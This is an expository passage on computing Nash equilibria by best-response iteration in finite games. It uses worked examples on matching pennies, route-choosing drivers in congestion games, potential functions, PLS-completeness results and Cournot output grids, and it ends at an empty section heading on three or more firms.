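# Iterative best-response computation of Nash equilibria in finite games, and when it converges

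## Best responses, fixed points and what a finite game guarantees

Best-response iteration is a procedure for finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It starts from any set of choices. The players then take turns, each switching to whatever is best for them given the others' current choices, and the procedure stops once a full round passes without a switch. Antoine Augustin Cournot reasoned this way about rival producers in 1838. Modellers of electricity markets call the procedure diagonalization and use it to compute how competing power companies would bid or produce.

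Each step is an ordinary optimization problem with a single decision-maker, which explains much of the procedure's popularity. The University of Pisa lecture slides *Algorithmic game theory* (2025) add that a player needs to know only the other players' current strategies, not their payoffs. It is harder to tell whether the steps will reach an equilibrium, because a game being finite does not guarantee that they will. The argument that a finite game must have an equilibrium, and that a search through finitely many possibilities must find it, combines several claims, only some of which are true.

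### Games, profiles and equilibria

Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) defines a finite game as n players, each with a finite set of strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' strategies. A combination with one strategy for each player is called a profile. Three players with ten strategies each have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 profiles.

Now hold everyone's strategy fixed except that of player i. A best response for player i is a strategy that gives i the highest payoff against the others' current strategies. A finite list of payoffs always has a highest entry, so a best response always exists, and there may be several if payoffs tie. Write a₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i, and uᵢ for i's payoff. Then the set of best responses is

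bᵢ(a₋ᵢ) = the strategies aᵢ that maximize uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

A pure equilibrium is a profile in which each player's single chosen strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. Let B be the map that takes a profile to the set of all profiles made up of best responses to it. A pure equilibrium is then a fixed point of B, meaning a profile that belongs to the set B assigns to it. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, expressed the same idea in terms of "countering". One profile counters another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. Best-response iteration is the most direct way to search for such a profile, because it applies the map repeatedly and checks whether the output ever includes the input.

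### Sequential and simultaneous updating

There are two standard ways of applying it. In sequential updating, which numerical analysts call Gauss-Seidel after a method for solving linear equations, the players move one at a time:

1. Choose a starting profile and an order of play.
2. Take the first player in the order. If this player's strategy is already a best response to the others' current strategies, keep it. Otherwise replace it with a best response.
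3. Do the same for the next player, who responds to the newest strategies, and continue until every player has had a turn. This completes a round.
4. If no strategy changed during the round, stop. Otherwise begin another round.

In simultaneous updating, or Jacobi updating, everyone moves at once:

1. Choose a starting profile.
2. For each player, find a best response to the strategies that the others used in the previous round, keeping the current strategy if it is already one.
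3. Replace all the strategies together.
4. If the new profile equals the old one, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The sequential and simultaneous forms are special cases of a single algorithm, which appears in Sagratella's *Computing all solutions of Nash equilibrium problems with discrete strategy sets* (2015) and in *Best-response algorithms for a class of monotone Nash equilibrium problems* (2023). At each step, the modeller picks a subset of the players and updates only their strategies. Picking one player at a time in rotation gives the sequential form, and picking all of them gives the simultaneous form.

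In either form, the stopping test also proves that the result is a pure equilibrium, because the procedure stops only when every player has looked for a better strategy and found none. The proof holds only if the search is sure to find a better strategy whenever one exists in the player's strategy set. Sagratella notes that finding a true best response can be demanding when strategies consist of many integer variables.

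One of Nash's examples from 1951 is enough to separate the two forms. Two players each choose Left or Right. Both receive 1 if their choices match and −10 if they do not. The game's best-response graph has the four profiles at the corners of a square, with an arrow from one corner to another wherever a single player would strictly gain by moving to a best response. Two arrows leave (Left, Right), because the first player can switch to Right or the second can switch to Left. Two arrows likewise leave (Right, Left), and none leaves (Left, Left) or (Right, Right). Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that the corners without outgoing arrows, known as sinks, are exactly the pure equilibria.

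If the players start at (Left, Right) and update sequentially, whoever moves first switches to match the other, and neither switches after that. They end at (Right, Right) if player 1 moves first and at (Left, Left) if player 2 does. Both of these pure equilibria are one switch away, but simultaneous updating from the same start never reaches either. Both players switch to (Right, Left), mismatch again and switch back, so they receive −10 in every round.

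### Nash's theorem and the need for probabilities

Every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and players draw from their distributions independently. In a mixed equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own probabilities. Besides its two pure equilibria, the matching game above has a mixed one in which each player picks Left half the time. Against such an opponent, Left and Right both give an expected payoff of (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5, so neither player has a reason to change.

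Nash's proof of 1951 builds a map whose fixed points are the equilibria. Take any profile of mixed strategies. For each player and each pure strategy a, let g(a) be what the player would gain by switching to a outright, or zero if the switch brings no gain. Then shift the player's probabilities toward the profitable strategies:

new probability of a = (old probability of a + g(a)) / (1 + the sum of g over all the player's strategies).

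Small changes in the probabilities produce small changes in the gains, so the map is continuous. It also keeps the probabilities non-negative and adding up to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies to continuous maps from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. By the theorem, the map leaves at least one profile unchanged.

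It remains to show that a profile the formula leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. A player's expected payoff is an average over the pure strategies in use, so at least one of those strategies has a payoff no higher than the average. Its gain is zero, so the formula simply divides its old probability by 1 plus the total of the player's gains. Since that probability is positive, it can stay the same only if the total is zero. The player therefore cannot gain by switching, and the same reasoning applies to every other player.

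The earlier proof, from 1950, works directly with best responses and uses Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that send a point to a set of points. Kakutani's theorem requires each of those sets to be convex, and this requirement shows most clearly why probabilities matter. In an example from the Pisa slides, a couple chooses between football and dancing. He receives 2 and she receives 1 if both go to football, the payoffs are reversed if both go dancing, and each receives nothing if they go separately. If he goes to football with probability p, her best response is football when p is above 2/3 and dancing when p is below 2/3. At exactly 2/3 she is indifferent, so every mixture of the two is also a best response. Without those mixtures, her response would jump from one choice to the other and could skip the point where an equilibrium should lie.

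Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems do not apply to pure strategies alone. The pure-strategy profiles of a finite game are isolated points, and a map on isolated points can move every one of them, for example by swapping two points. The theorems become applicable once players can randomize, because the mixed-strategy profiles form a convex set.

Neither proof shows how to compute an equilibrium. A player always has a pure best response, even against opponents who randomize, because the expected payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of its pure strategies and cannot exceed the largest of them. Best-response iteration that moves from one pure strategy to another will therefore never produce a mixed equilibrium by itself, although some methods reach one by storing the best responses and solving a smaller game over them.

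### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At (Heads, Heads), the second player wants to switch to Tails. At (Heads, Tails), the first player wants to switch to Tails. At (Tails, Tails), the second player wants to switch to Heads. At (Tails, Heads), the first player wants to switch to Heads, which leads back to (Heads, Heads). Each profile has one outgoing arrow in the best-response graph, and the four arrows form a closed loop, called a best-response cycle. The graph has no sink, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Its only equilibrium is mixed, with each player showing heads half the time.

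Games that are not purely competitive can also lack a pure equilibrium. In an example from Sagratella, two players choose whole numbers x and y from 0 to 9. The first minimizes the cost ½x² + xy − 9x and the second minimizes ½y² − xy. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best responses, which are x = 9 − y for the first player and y = x for the second. Together these require 2x = 9, which no whole number satisfies. If fractions were allowed, both players would choose 4.5 in equilibrium. The costs are smooth and strongly convex in each player's own choice, and the version with fractions satisfies the usual textbook conditions, but restricting the choices to a finite grid removes the equilibrium.

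Best-response iteration on this game cycles instead of converging. If play starts from (5, 5) and the first player moves first, the profiles run (4, 5), (4, 4), (5, 4), (5, 5) and then repeat, forming a small matching-pennies loop around the missing point at 4.5. From (0, 0), the profiles run (9, 0), (9, 9), (0, 9), (0, 0), which is the widest loop the grid allows. There are five such loops, and the second player's starting number determines which one the iteration enters. A modeller who saw only the small loop might report an answer of "about 4.5", but would have no answer to report after seeing only the widest one.

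### Why the iteration must stop or cycle

Finiteness guarantees that the iteration eventually repeats itself if the players always move in the same order and a fixed rule picks among tied best responses. Under these conditions, the profile at the end of one round determines the profile at the end of the next. If the game has M profiles, the starting profile and the profiles at the end of the first M rounds form a list of M + 1 entries, so at least one profile occurs twice. From its second occurrence onward, the iteration repeats what it did after the first.

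If the repeat comes after a single round, the iteration has found an equilibrium. Each player has exactly one turn per round, so if a round ends where it began, nobody changed strategy and everyone was playing a best response. If the repeat takes two or more rounds, the iteration cycles through the same profiles forever. The argument also covers simultaneous updating, but not an order of play that is redrawn at random, because a different player may move next when the iteration returns to an old profile.

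For two players the list can be much shorter. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, use a different graph, in which each point is one player's strategy and an arrow leads from it to the other player's best response. Without ties, exactly one arrow leaves each point. If each player has 100 strategies, the game has 10,000 profiles but this graph has only 200 points, so alternating play must return to an earlier strategy within 200 moves. A loop of two arrows is a pure equilibrium, because its two strategies are best responses to each other, and any longer loop is a best-response cycle.

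Even in a game that has a pure equilibrium, best-response iteration may cycle instead of stopping. Suppose the players of matching pennies have a third option, Edge, which is to stand the coin on its edge. If both play Edge, each gets 2, and if only one does, each gets −2. (Edge, Edge) is then a pure equilibrium, but Edge is never a best response to heads or tails. An iteration that starts with both players on heads or tails therefore cycles as it does in the original game. The four profiles made up of heads and tails form a trap, a set that best-response moves cannot leave and that contains no pure equilibrium.

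The order of play can prevent the iteration from converging. Heinrich and colleagues give a game with three players, two strategies each and one pure equilibrium. From a certain starting profile, the fixed order 1, 2, 3 makes the iteration cycle forever through four of the eight profiles. If the next player is chosen at random, the iteration eventually reaches the equilibrium with probability 1. Milchtaich studies the property behind this difference, which he calls weak acyclicity. In a weakly acyclic game, from every profile some sequence of improving moves leads to an equilibrium, though other sequences may cycle.

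### Ties and staying put

In both versions of the procedure above, a player who is already playing a best response keeps their current strategy, even if another strategy would do equally well. Without this rule, an iteration that would otherwise stop can cycle.

*Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two vehicles at a junction each announce a priority of 0 or 1. The higher number goes first, and on a tie the first vehicle goes first. Each vehicle cares only about its place in the queue. From (0, 0), the second vehicle gains by announcing 1, and the first then gains by announcing 1 as well. At (1, 1), the second vehicle will be last whatever it announces. Under the stay-put rule it keeps its 1, and the iteration stops at an equilibrium. If a program instead always chooses the lowest of the tied best responses, the second vehicle drops to 0 and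 is still last. The first vehicle, which now goes first either way, also drops to 0, and the pair is back at (0, 0). Each of the four moves was a best response, but the iteration passed through two pure equilibria, (1, 1) and (1, 0), without stopping at either.

For this reason the best-response graph has an arrow only where a player strictly gains by switching, and under the stay-put rule an iteration that reaches a pure equilibrium remains there. The counting argument still holds because whether a player stays put depends only on the current profile. A player who moves may have several equally good strategies to switch to, so the procedure also needs a fixed rule for choosing among them.

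Staying put can leave the iteration at an equilibrium that is worse for both players. In another of Nash's examples, two players each choose between two strategies, a and b. Each receives 1 if both play a and 0 otherwise. The profile (b, b) is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone still gets 0, so an iteration that starts there stops there. If either player did switch to a, the other would follow at once and both would be better off. Nash labelled (b, b) an example of instability, but the stopping test accepts it just as it accepts (a, a).

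### How long it takes

The counting argument also limits the number of rounds, but the limit is rarely useful. Ten firms that each choose a whole-number price from 0 to 100 have 101¹⁰ profiles, about 10²⁰, and no computer will run that many rounds. Special structure can make the limit much smaller. Sagratella considers firms that sell one product each and face linear demand. Suppose all the products are substitutes, every price starts at its minimum, and firms break ties without lowering their prices. A higher price from one firm then never gives another a reason to lower its own, so prices only rise, and each can rise at most 100 times. Simultaneous updating therefore reaches an equilibrium within 10 × 100 + 1 = 1,001 rounds.

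In other games a potential function, a single number that rises with every improving move, rules out cycles. Not every game has one. *The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability* (2026) shows a best-response cycle in a network-building game, which proves that the game has no potential function. Even where cycles are impossible, the number of improving steps needed to reach an equilibrium can grow exponentially with the size of the game, according to the lecture slides *Potential Games* (2026) from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia.

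A modeller who knows only that a game is finite must therefore still find out whether it has a pure equilibrium, whether the iteration reaches one from the chosen start and in the chosen order, and, if so, how many rounds it takes.

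## Drivers choosing routes: a game in which best responding always stops

In some games, best-response iteration with one player moving at a time never cycles, whatever the starting profile and the order of play. The economist Robert Rosenthal described the best-known family of such games, called congestion games, in 1973. In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route. The delay on each resource depends only on how many players use it. Each player wants to minimize the total delay on the resources they choose, so a best response is a set with the lowest total delay.

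### Six drivers and two roads

Six drivers travel between the same two towns and can each take road A or road B. When k drivers use a road, the trip takes k minutes on A and 2k minutes on B. All six start on A and update sequentially, from driver 1 to driver 6.

| Driver to move | Minutes if staying on A | Minutes if switching to B | Choice | Drivers on A and B afterwards | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
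| (start) | | | | 6 and 0 | 21 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | switches, saves 4 | 5 and 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | switches, saves 1 | 4 and 2 | 16 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 6 | stay | 4 and 2 | 16 |

In the second round, drivers 1 and 2 compare 4 minutes on B with 5 on A and stay on B. The others also keep their routes, so the iteration stops. All six drivers now travel for 4 minutes.

The last column is Rosenthal's potential. For each road, add up the delays it would have with one driver, with two drivers and so on up to the current number n, and then add the roads together:

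Φ = the sum over all roads of d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n).

The potential starts at 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. After the first move it is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) + 2 = 17, and after the second it is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) + (2 + 4) = 16. It falls by 4 and then by 1, the same amounts the two movers save. When driver 1 switches from A to B, the sum for A loses its last term, 6, which was driver 1's old delay, and the sum for B gains the term 2, which is driver 1's new delay.

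Total travel time, by contrast, can fall by more than the moving driver saves. It falls from 36 minutes to 27 and then to 24. The first fall is 9 minutes, although driver 1 saves only 4, because the five drivers left on A save a minute each. The potential tracks only the moving driver's saving, and Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, remark that it has no intuitive meaning as a measure of social welfare.

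With zero to six drivers on B, the potential is 21, 17, 16, 18, 23, 31 and 42. Its only local minimum is at two drivers, so every sequential run ends with four on A and two on B. The two on B can be chosen in 15 ways, so 15 of the game's 64 profiles are pure equilibria. The starting profile and the order of play determine which one a run reaches. If all six start on B, drivers 1 to 4 switch to A in turn, saving 11, 8, 5 and 2 minutes, and drivers 5 and 6 stay on B.

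Simultaneous updating never finds any of them from the same start. Each driver on A compares 6 minutes there with 2 minutes alone on B, so all six switch. Each then takes 12 minutes on B and expects 1 minute alone on A, so all six switch back. They switch back and forth forever, averaging 9 minutes a trip. Each driver's comparison is correct for someone who switches alone, and only for such moves does the potential fall by the time the mover saves. When all six move together, the potential alternates between 21 and 42.

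### Why the moves must end

Real routes consist of several roads and can overlap, but the same calculation works. Suppose a player switches from one set of resources to another. Resources in both sets keep the same number of users. Each resource the player leaves loses the last term of its sum, which is the delay the player had there, and each resource the player joins gains a term equal to the delay the player will have there. So Φ changes by exactly as much as the player's total delay. The calculation doesn't require delays to rise with traffic, so it also covers players who split the fixed cost of a shared facility, where each additional user lowers the others' shares.

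A small network from Fabrikant and colleagues shows this with overlapping routes. Three drivers travel from S to T along one-way roads that pass through X, Y or both. The delays with one, two and three users are:

- S to X: 2, 3, 5
- S to Y: 4, 6, 7
- X to Y: 1, 2, 8
- X to T: 2, 3, 6
- Y to T: 1, 5, 6

The first driver takes S–X–Y–T at a cost of 9, the second takes S–X–T at a cost of 5, and the third takes S–Y–T at a cost of 9. The potential is 18. If the third driver moves first, their best response is S–X–T, which lowers their cost to 8 and the potential to 17. The first driver's cost also drops to 7 because the road from Y to T is less busy. Switching to S–Y–T lowers it to 5, and the potential falls by the same 2, to 15. The three drivers now have costs of 5, 6 and 6, and none can lower their own cost by switching routes alone.

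Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley generalized the argument in 1996. For a game stated in costs, a potential is a function that assigns a number to each profile and strictly falls whenever a single player lowers their own cost. Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game with a potential has a pure equilibrium, and that every sequence of single-player improvements ends. Since the potential falls with each improvement, no profile can occur twice in the sequence. There are finitely many profiles, so the sequence must end, and it can only end at a profile where no player can improve, which is a pure equilibrium.

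Game theorists call this the finite improvement property. It is stronger than best-response iteration needs, because play stops even if players take any improvement, however small, and move in any order, including a random one. Games without a potential lack this guarantee. The property depends on the stay-put rule, because a switch between two equally good strategies need not lower the potential.

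The converse also holds. If every improvement sequence in a finite game ends, the length of the longest improvement sequence starting from each profile is a potential. An improving move always leads to a profile with a smaller value, since otherwise the earlier profile would have a longer sequence. This potential is of little practical help because computing it seems to take exponential time, as Fabrikant and colleagues observe of a similar construction.

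### Exact and ordinal potentials

Rosenthal's potential is exact, meaning that it changes by the same amount as the mover's cost. Monderer and Shapley's test for an exact potential uses loops of four moves, in which two players take turns switching between two strategies each while everyone else stays fixed. A game has an exact potential if and only if the movers' payoff changes add up to zero around every such loop. In matching pennies, the mover gains 2 at each of the four moves, so an exact potential would have to rise by 8 and also return to its starting value, which is impossible.

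They also proved that every game with an exact potential can be rewritten as a congestion game. Results about drivers and roads therefore apply to games unrelated to traffic, such as the standard model of firms choosing output under linear demand.

An ordinal potential must rise whenever a player's move improves their payoff, but it need not rise by the same amount as the payoff. Fabrikant and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which people choose between two parties. Each pair of people has a weight, positive for friends and negative for enemies. A person adds up their weights with people in their own party and subtracts their weights with people in the other. Their payoff is 1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. If someone has a friend of weight 2 in their own party and a friend of weight 5 in the other, switching parties changes the result from −3 to +3. Their payoff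 rises by 2, as it does for every improving move. The potential is the total weight of all pairs in the same party minus the total weight of all pairs in different parties. It rises by 6 in this example and by varying amounts for other improving moves, but it always rises, so it is an ordinal potential.

Ordinal potentials also cover some traffic that Rosenthal's formula does not. Suppose the delay on a road depends on which vehicles use it, so a truck may slow traffic more than a car, and suppose each vehicle uses just one of several parallel roads. Fabrikant and colleagues show that improving switches still come to an end. List all the vehicles' delays from longest to shortest. A vehicle that switches gets a shorter delay. The vehicles it leaves behind are no worse off, and those it joins share its new delay. The list therefore becomes smaller in dictionary order, meaning that the first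 entry to change gets smaller. This argument does not hold in more general networks, where such games can lack a pure equilibrium.

### How many moves it takes

If all delays are whole numbers, each move lowers Rosenthal's potential by at least 1, so the six drivers can make at most 42 − 16 = 26 moves. The same calculation gives a useful limit for any game with small whole-number delays, but it is much less useful when delays have many digits. A delay of a billion billion takes only 19 digits to write, but a potential of that size could take a billion billion moves to reach its minimum.

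Computer scientists consider an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. This standard is informative only for games with a compact description, such as a road map with a delay function for each road. If the description were a table of every profile's payoffs, an algorithm that checked every entry would count as fast.

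David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class PLS, short for polynomial local search, in 1988. It contains problems in which the task is to find a solution that no small change can improve. Each candidate solution has an objective value and a set of neighbouring solutions, and a fast procedure must either return a neighbour with a lower value or establish that there is none. Congestion games fit this description. The candidates are profiles, the objective is Φ, and a profile's neighbours are those reached when a single player switches. A driver may have too many routes to list, but finding the best one is a shortest-path computation, as *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Giannakopoulos, 2023) points out.

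A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it and the solutions quickly translated back. A fast algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of PLS, but nobody knows of such an algorithm. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, even if all players choose from the same set of strategies. It is also PLS-complete in road networks if drivers have different origins and destinations.

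The proof for general congestion games starts from a known PLS-complete problem in which each person must join one of two groups. Certain trios have a weight, which counts as a penalty if all three members join the same group. The task is to find a division whose total penalty no single person can reduce by switching. The corresponding congestion game has two resources for each trio, one for each group. A resource has no delay with one or two users and a delay equal to the trio's weight with three. A person who joins a group uses that group's resource for every trio they belong to. Each person's total delay then equals the sum of the penalties they could remove by switching, and Φ equals the total penalty. The pure equilibria of the game are the divisions the original problem asks for.

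PLS-completeness implies that every possible algorithm is slow in the worst case only if PLS has no fast general method, as is believed. Best-response iteration can be shown to be slow without that assumption. Fabrikant and colleagues show that some games have starting profiles from which every equilibrium is exponentially many improving moves away, so even an ideal order of play would not help. They also show how to turn any problem in PLS into a game that has an ordinal potential and whose pure equilibria are exactly the problem's solutions, so having an ordinal potential does not rule out slow convergence. *Compensation Design* (2026) studies a payment scheme that creates a game with a potential among the participants. Some of the game's improvement sequences are exponentially long in the number of participants, and finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete.

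### Slow iteration on easy problems

Best-response iteration can be slow even where another method finds an equilibrium quickly. If all drivers share the same origin and destination and delays never fall as traffic grows, Fabrikant and colleagues compute an equilibrium by minimizing Φ. They replace each road with n parallel lanes, where n is the number of drivers. Each lane holds one driver, and the lanes have delays d(1), d(2) and so on up to d(n). They then find the way to send n drivers through this network with the least total delay, a standard problem with fast algorithms. In the example with six drivers, the lanes on A have delays of 1 to 6 and those on B have delays of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. The six lanes with the smallest delays are those with delays 1, 2, 3 and 4 on A and 2 and 4 on B, which gives the four–two split and a potential of 16. Heiner Ackermann, Heiko Röglin and Berthold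 Vöcking showed in 2008 that best-response iteration can take exponentially many moves in networks of this kind from certain starting profiles, whatever order the drivers move in.

*Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) gives a simpler construction still, an optimization problem with 2n + 1 variables arranged in a line. Each variable takes one of five values, and a table of weights links each pair of neighbours. If each variable is a player whose payoff is the sum of the weights from its own tables, the total weight is an exact potential. From the all-zero profile, exactly one improving move is available at each step, so the order of play and the choice between better and best responses make no difference. The sequence has 2ⁿ⁺³ − 7 moves, each of which raises the total by exactly 1. With 41 players that is 8,388,601 moves, or more than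 200,000 rounds of sequential updating. A standard algorithm that works along the line from one end to the other finds the profile with the highest total weight in polynomial time.

If each of the n variables has two possible values instead of five, every improvement sequence has at most on the order of n² moves. For three or four values, it is still unknown whether some starting profiles lead only to exponentially long sequences.

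### Structures that guarantee short paths

Best responding is fast if each player uses a single resource, as the six drivers do. With n players and m roads, the game contains at most n × m different delays. If we sort them and replace each delay with its position in the list, every driver makes the same choices as before, because a driver only needs to know which of two delays is shorter. The delays are now whole numbers no larger than nm, so Φ, which is a sum of n of them, is at most n²m. Each move lowers Φ by at least 1, so the iteration ends within n²m moves, however many digits the original delays had. For 1,000 drivers and ten roads, the limit is 10 million moves.

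Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking extended this result to players who use several resources, provided that each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid. This means that a player's strategies all have the same size and obey an exchange rule. Given any two strategies, each resource found only in the first can be replaced with some resource from the second to form another permitted strategy. The rule holds when a player may choose any three roads from a list, or must connect all the points of a network without forming a loop. A player can then reach a best response by swapping one resource at a time, never for one with a longer delay, so the sorted-list argument still applies. If each strategy contains r resources, best-response iteration ends within n²mr moves. They also proved that no weaker condition on the structure of the strategy sets guarantees polynomial time. Routes through a network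 usually violate the exchange rule, because replacing one road forces a driver to replace others.

Limiting how many others each player interacts with can also help. In a version of the party game with only rivals, each person pays the weights of the rivals in their own party. Heimann and colleagues report the state of knowledge on this problem, which computer scientists call Max-Cut:

| Most rivals per person | What is known |
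|---|---|
| 3 | Every improvement sequence has at most on the order of n² moves |
| 4 | From some starting profiles, every sequence is exponentially long; PLS-completeness is open |
| 5 | Finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete |

This game can be written as a congestion game with two resources for each pair of rivals, one per party, where a resource has a delay only if both rivals use it. Four resources per strategy are therefore enough for exponentially long sequences. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) leaves open how hard it is to find a pure equilibrium in congestion games where each strategy has at most two resources.

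### Settling for less than an exact equilibrium

Suppose drivers don't switch routes for a small gain. In an α-approximate equilibrium, no player can reduce their cost by more than a factor of α. With α = 1.1, for example, a driver with a 33-minute trip switches only if another route takes less than 30 minutes. Ignoring small gains may not shorten the iteration, because each move lowers the potential only by the mover's saving. A player whose cost is a tiny fraction of the potential can halve that cost and barely lower the potential.

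Alexander Skopalik and Berthold Vöcking showed in 2008 that finding an α-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for any constant α above 1. Scheder and Tantow (2025) give a much shorter proof in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*. They start from a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, each involving at most four variables. Each variable is a player whose two strategies are yes and no. Each condition is violated by exactly one combination of its variables' values, and every player in a violated condition incurs a penalty equal to that condition's weight. The conditions are ranked by importance, and their weights are successive powers of 1 + α.

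For α = 2, the weights are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Suppose a player's switch repairs the condition with weight 27 and leaves all more important ones as they were. The player's delay was at least 27 before the switch and is at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 after it, even if the switch violates all the less important conditions. Every improving move in this game more than halves the mover's delay, so a rule that ignores smaller gains never excludes a move. The iteration can still take exponentially many steps. Scheder and Tantow obtain the same hardness when delays are polynomials in the number of users. However, the degree of these polynomials grows with the number of conditions, so the result does not cover delay functions of a fixed low degree.

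Allowing players to randomize does not remove the difficulty either. Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, so finding some equilibrium, pure or mixed, is no harder than finding a pure one. But Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding an equilibrium of either kind is complete for a class called CLS, even in road networks where each road's delay is a constant times its number of users. CLS consists of the problems in both PLS and PPAD, where PPAD is the class associated with finding mixed equilibria of arbitrary finite games. Most researchers regard CLS-completeness as strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

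### Why hard cases may be rare

Many of the slow games depend on numbers of very different sizes. With α = 2 and 50 conditions, the largest weight in Scheder and Tantow's game is about 2 × 10²³ times the smallest. In the construction by Heimann and colleagues, a scale parameter for the weights grows a hundredfold with every two variables along the line. Small relative errors in the large weights would exceed the small weights.

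Smoothed analysis makes this idea precise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed it in 2004 to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, is fast in practice despite needing exponential time in the worst case. An adversary picks the hardest problem they can, and smoothed analysis measures the algorithm's average running time over small random changes to that problem's numbers.

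Giannakopoulos applies this to congestion games. After scaling, every delay lies between 0 and 1 and is random, independently for each resource and each number of users. A parameter φ limits how concentrated the probabilities can be. At φ = 1 each delay is equally likely to take any value in the range, and as φ grows the adversary regains control. Players move only if they can cut their cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε. From any starting profile and in any order, they reach a (1 + ε)-approximate equilibrium after an expected number of moves of at most about

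φ × n² × m³ / ε,

ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of players and m the number of resources. The number of routes does not enter the formula, so the result also applies to large road networks.

The proof first bounds the number of moves in terms of the ratio of the largest delay to the smallest. When delays are random, the smallest is unlikely to be extremely small. If it is, the number of moves still cannot exceed the number of profiles, because no profile repeats. These cases are rare enough that, even with that many moves, the average stays polynomial.

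The known result for exact equilibria is narrower. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) proves that, with the random changes, improving moves reach an exact equilibrium in expected polynomial time in a restricted class of congestion games. This class can still encode Max-Cut with a fixed limit on the number of rivals, so finding a pure equilibrium in it is PLS-complete without the random changes.

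## Firms choosing output from a grid: move order, ties and step size

In Cournot's example, rival firms choose how much of the same good to produce. Quantities can vary continuously, so a modeller who wants a finite game has to restrict the firms to a grid, such as whole numbers of units. If demand is linear, this game has a potential, as the drivers' game does, so sequential updating on a finite grid must stop. The grid can create equilibria that the continuous game does not have, and the order of play and the treatment of ties then help determine which equilibrium the iteration finds.

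In the examples below, the price is 12 minus the firms' total output, and production costs nothing. A firm that produces q while the others produce s in total earns q(12 − s − q). On the grid, each firm chooses a whole number from 0 to 12. The price can be negative, as when firms must pay to dispose of a surplus. If the price stopped at zero, two firms producing 12 each would also be in equilibrium, because neither could raise the price above zero alone.

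### Two firms with continuous output

A firm's profit is zero at q = 0 and at q = 12 − s, and it peaks halfway between. The best response is therefore (12 − s)/2, or zero if s is more than 12. With two firms, the equations q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2 and q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2 have a single solution, in which both firms produce 4. Subtracting 4 from the best response to an output q gives

(12 − q)/2 − 4 = −(q − 4)/2.

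If one firm's output is too high by some amount, the other's response is too low by half that amount. If firm 2 starts at zero and firm 1 moves first, the firms take turns choosing 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75, 4.125 and so on. The ninth choice is within 0.01 of 4, but no choice is ever exactly 4, so a program needs a tolerance to decide when to stop.

Simultaneous updating also converges here, because each round at least halves the distance between any two profiles, measured by the larger of the two firms' differences in output. The map from one profile to the next is therefore a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed constant below 1. A contraction on a closed set of profiles has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any starting profile.

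### Equilibria created by the grid

When outputs must be whole numbers, the best response to a rival's even output q is still (12 − q)/2. If q is odd, this formula gives a fraction, and the whole numbers on either side of it are equally profitable. Against 3, a firm earns 4 × 5 = 20 by producing 4 and 5 × 4 = 20 by producing 5. Against 5, it earns 12 by producing either 3 or 4. So (5, 3) and (3, 5) are pure equilibria alongside (4, 4). Total profit is 32 in all three, but at (5, 3) the firms earn 20 and 12 instead of 16 each.

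The rule for ties determines which equilibrium the iteration finds. From (0, 0), with firm 1 moving first, the first two choices are again 6 and 3. Firm 1 then has two tied best responses, 4 and 5. If it chooses 4, the lower output, firm 2 responds with 4 and the iteration stops at (4, 4). If it chooses 5, firm 2 is already playing a best response and the iteration stops at (5, 3).

A small cost can remove the additional equilibria. If each unit costs 0.1 to produce, a firm whose rival produces 3 earns 19.6 from producing 4 and 19.5 from producing 5, so only (4, 4) remains. A grid can also create equilibria without ties. At a unit cost of 1.5, no best responses are tied, but the continuous equilibrium (3.5, 3.5) is not on the grid, and the grid game has the equilibria (4, 3) and (3, 4) instead.

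Nor does a finer grid reduce the number of equilibria when production is free:

| Step between permitted outputs | Pure equilibria with two firms |
|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 3), (6, 3), (3, 6) |
| 1 | (4, 4), (5, 3), (3, 5) |
| 0.5 | (4, 4), (4.5, 3.5), (3.5, 4.5) |
| 0.1 | (4, 4), (4.1, 3.9), (3.9, 4.1) |

Every step that divides 12 evenly gives exactly three equilibria. As the step shrinks, they move closer to (4, 4).

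### Three or more firms moving at once

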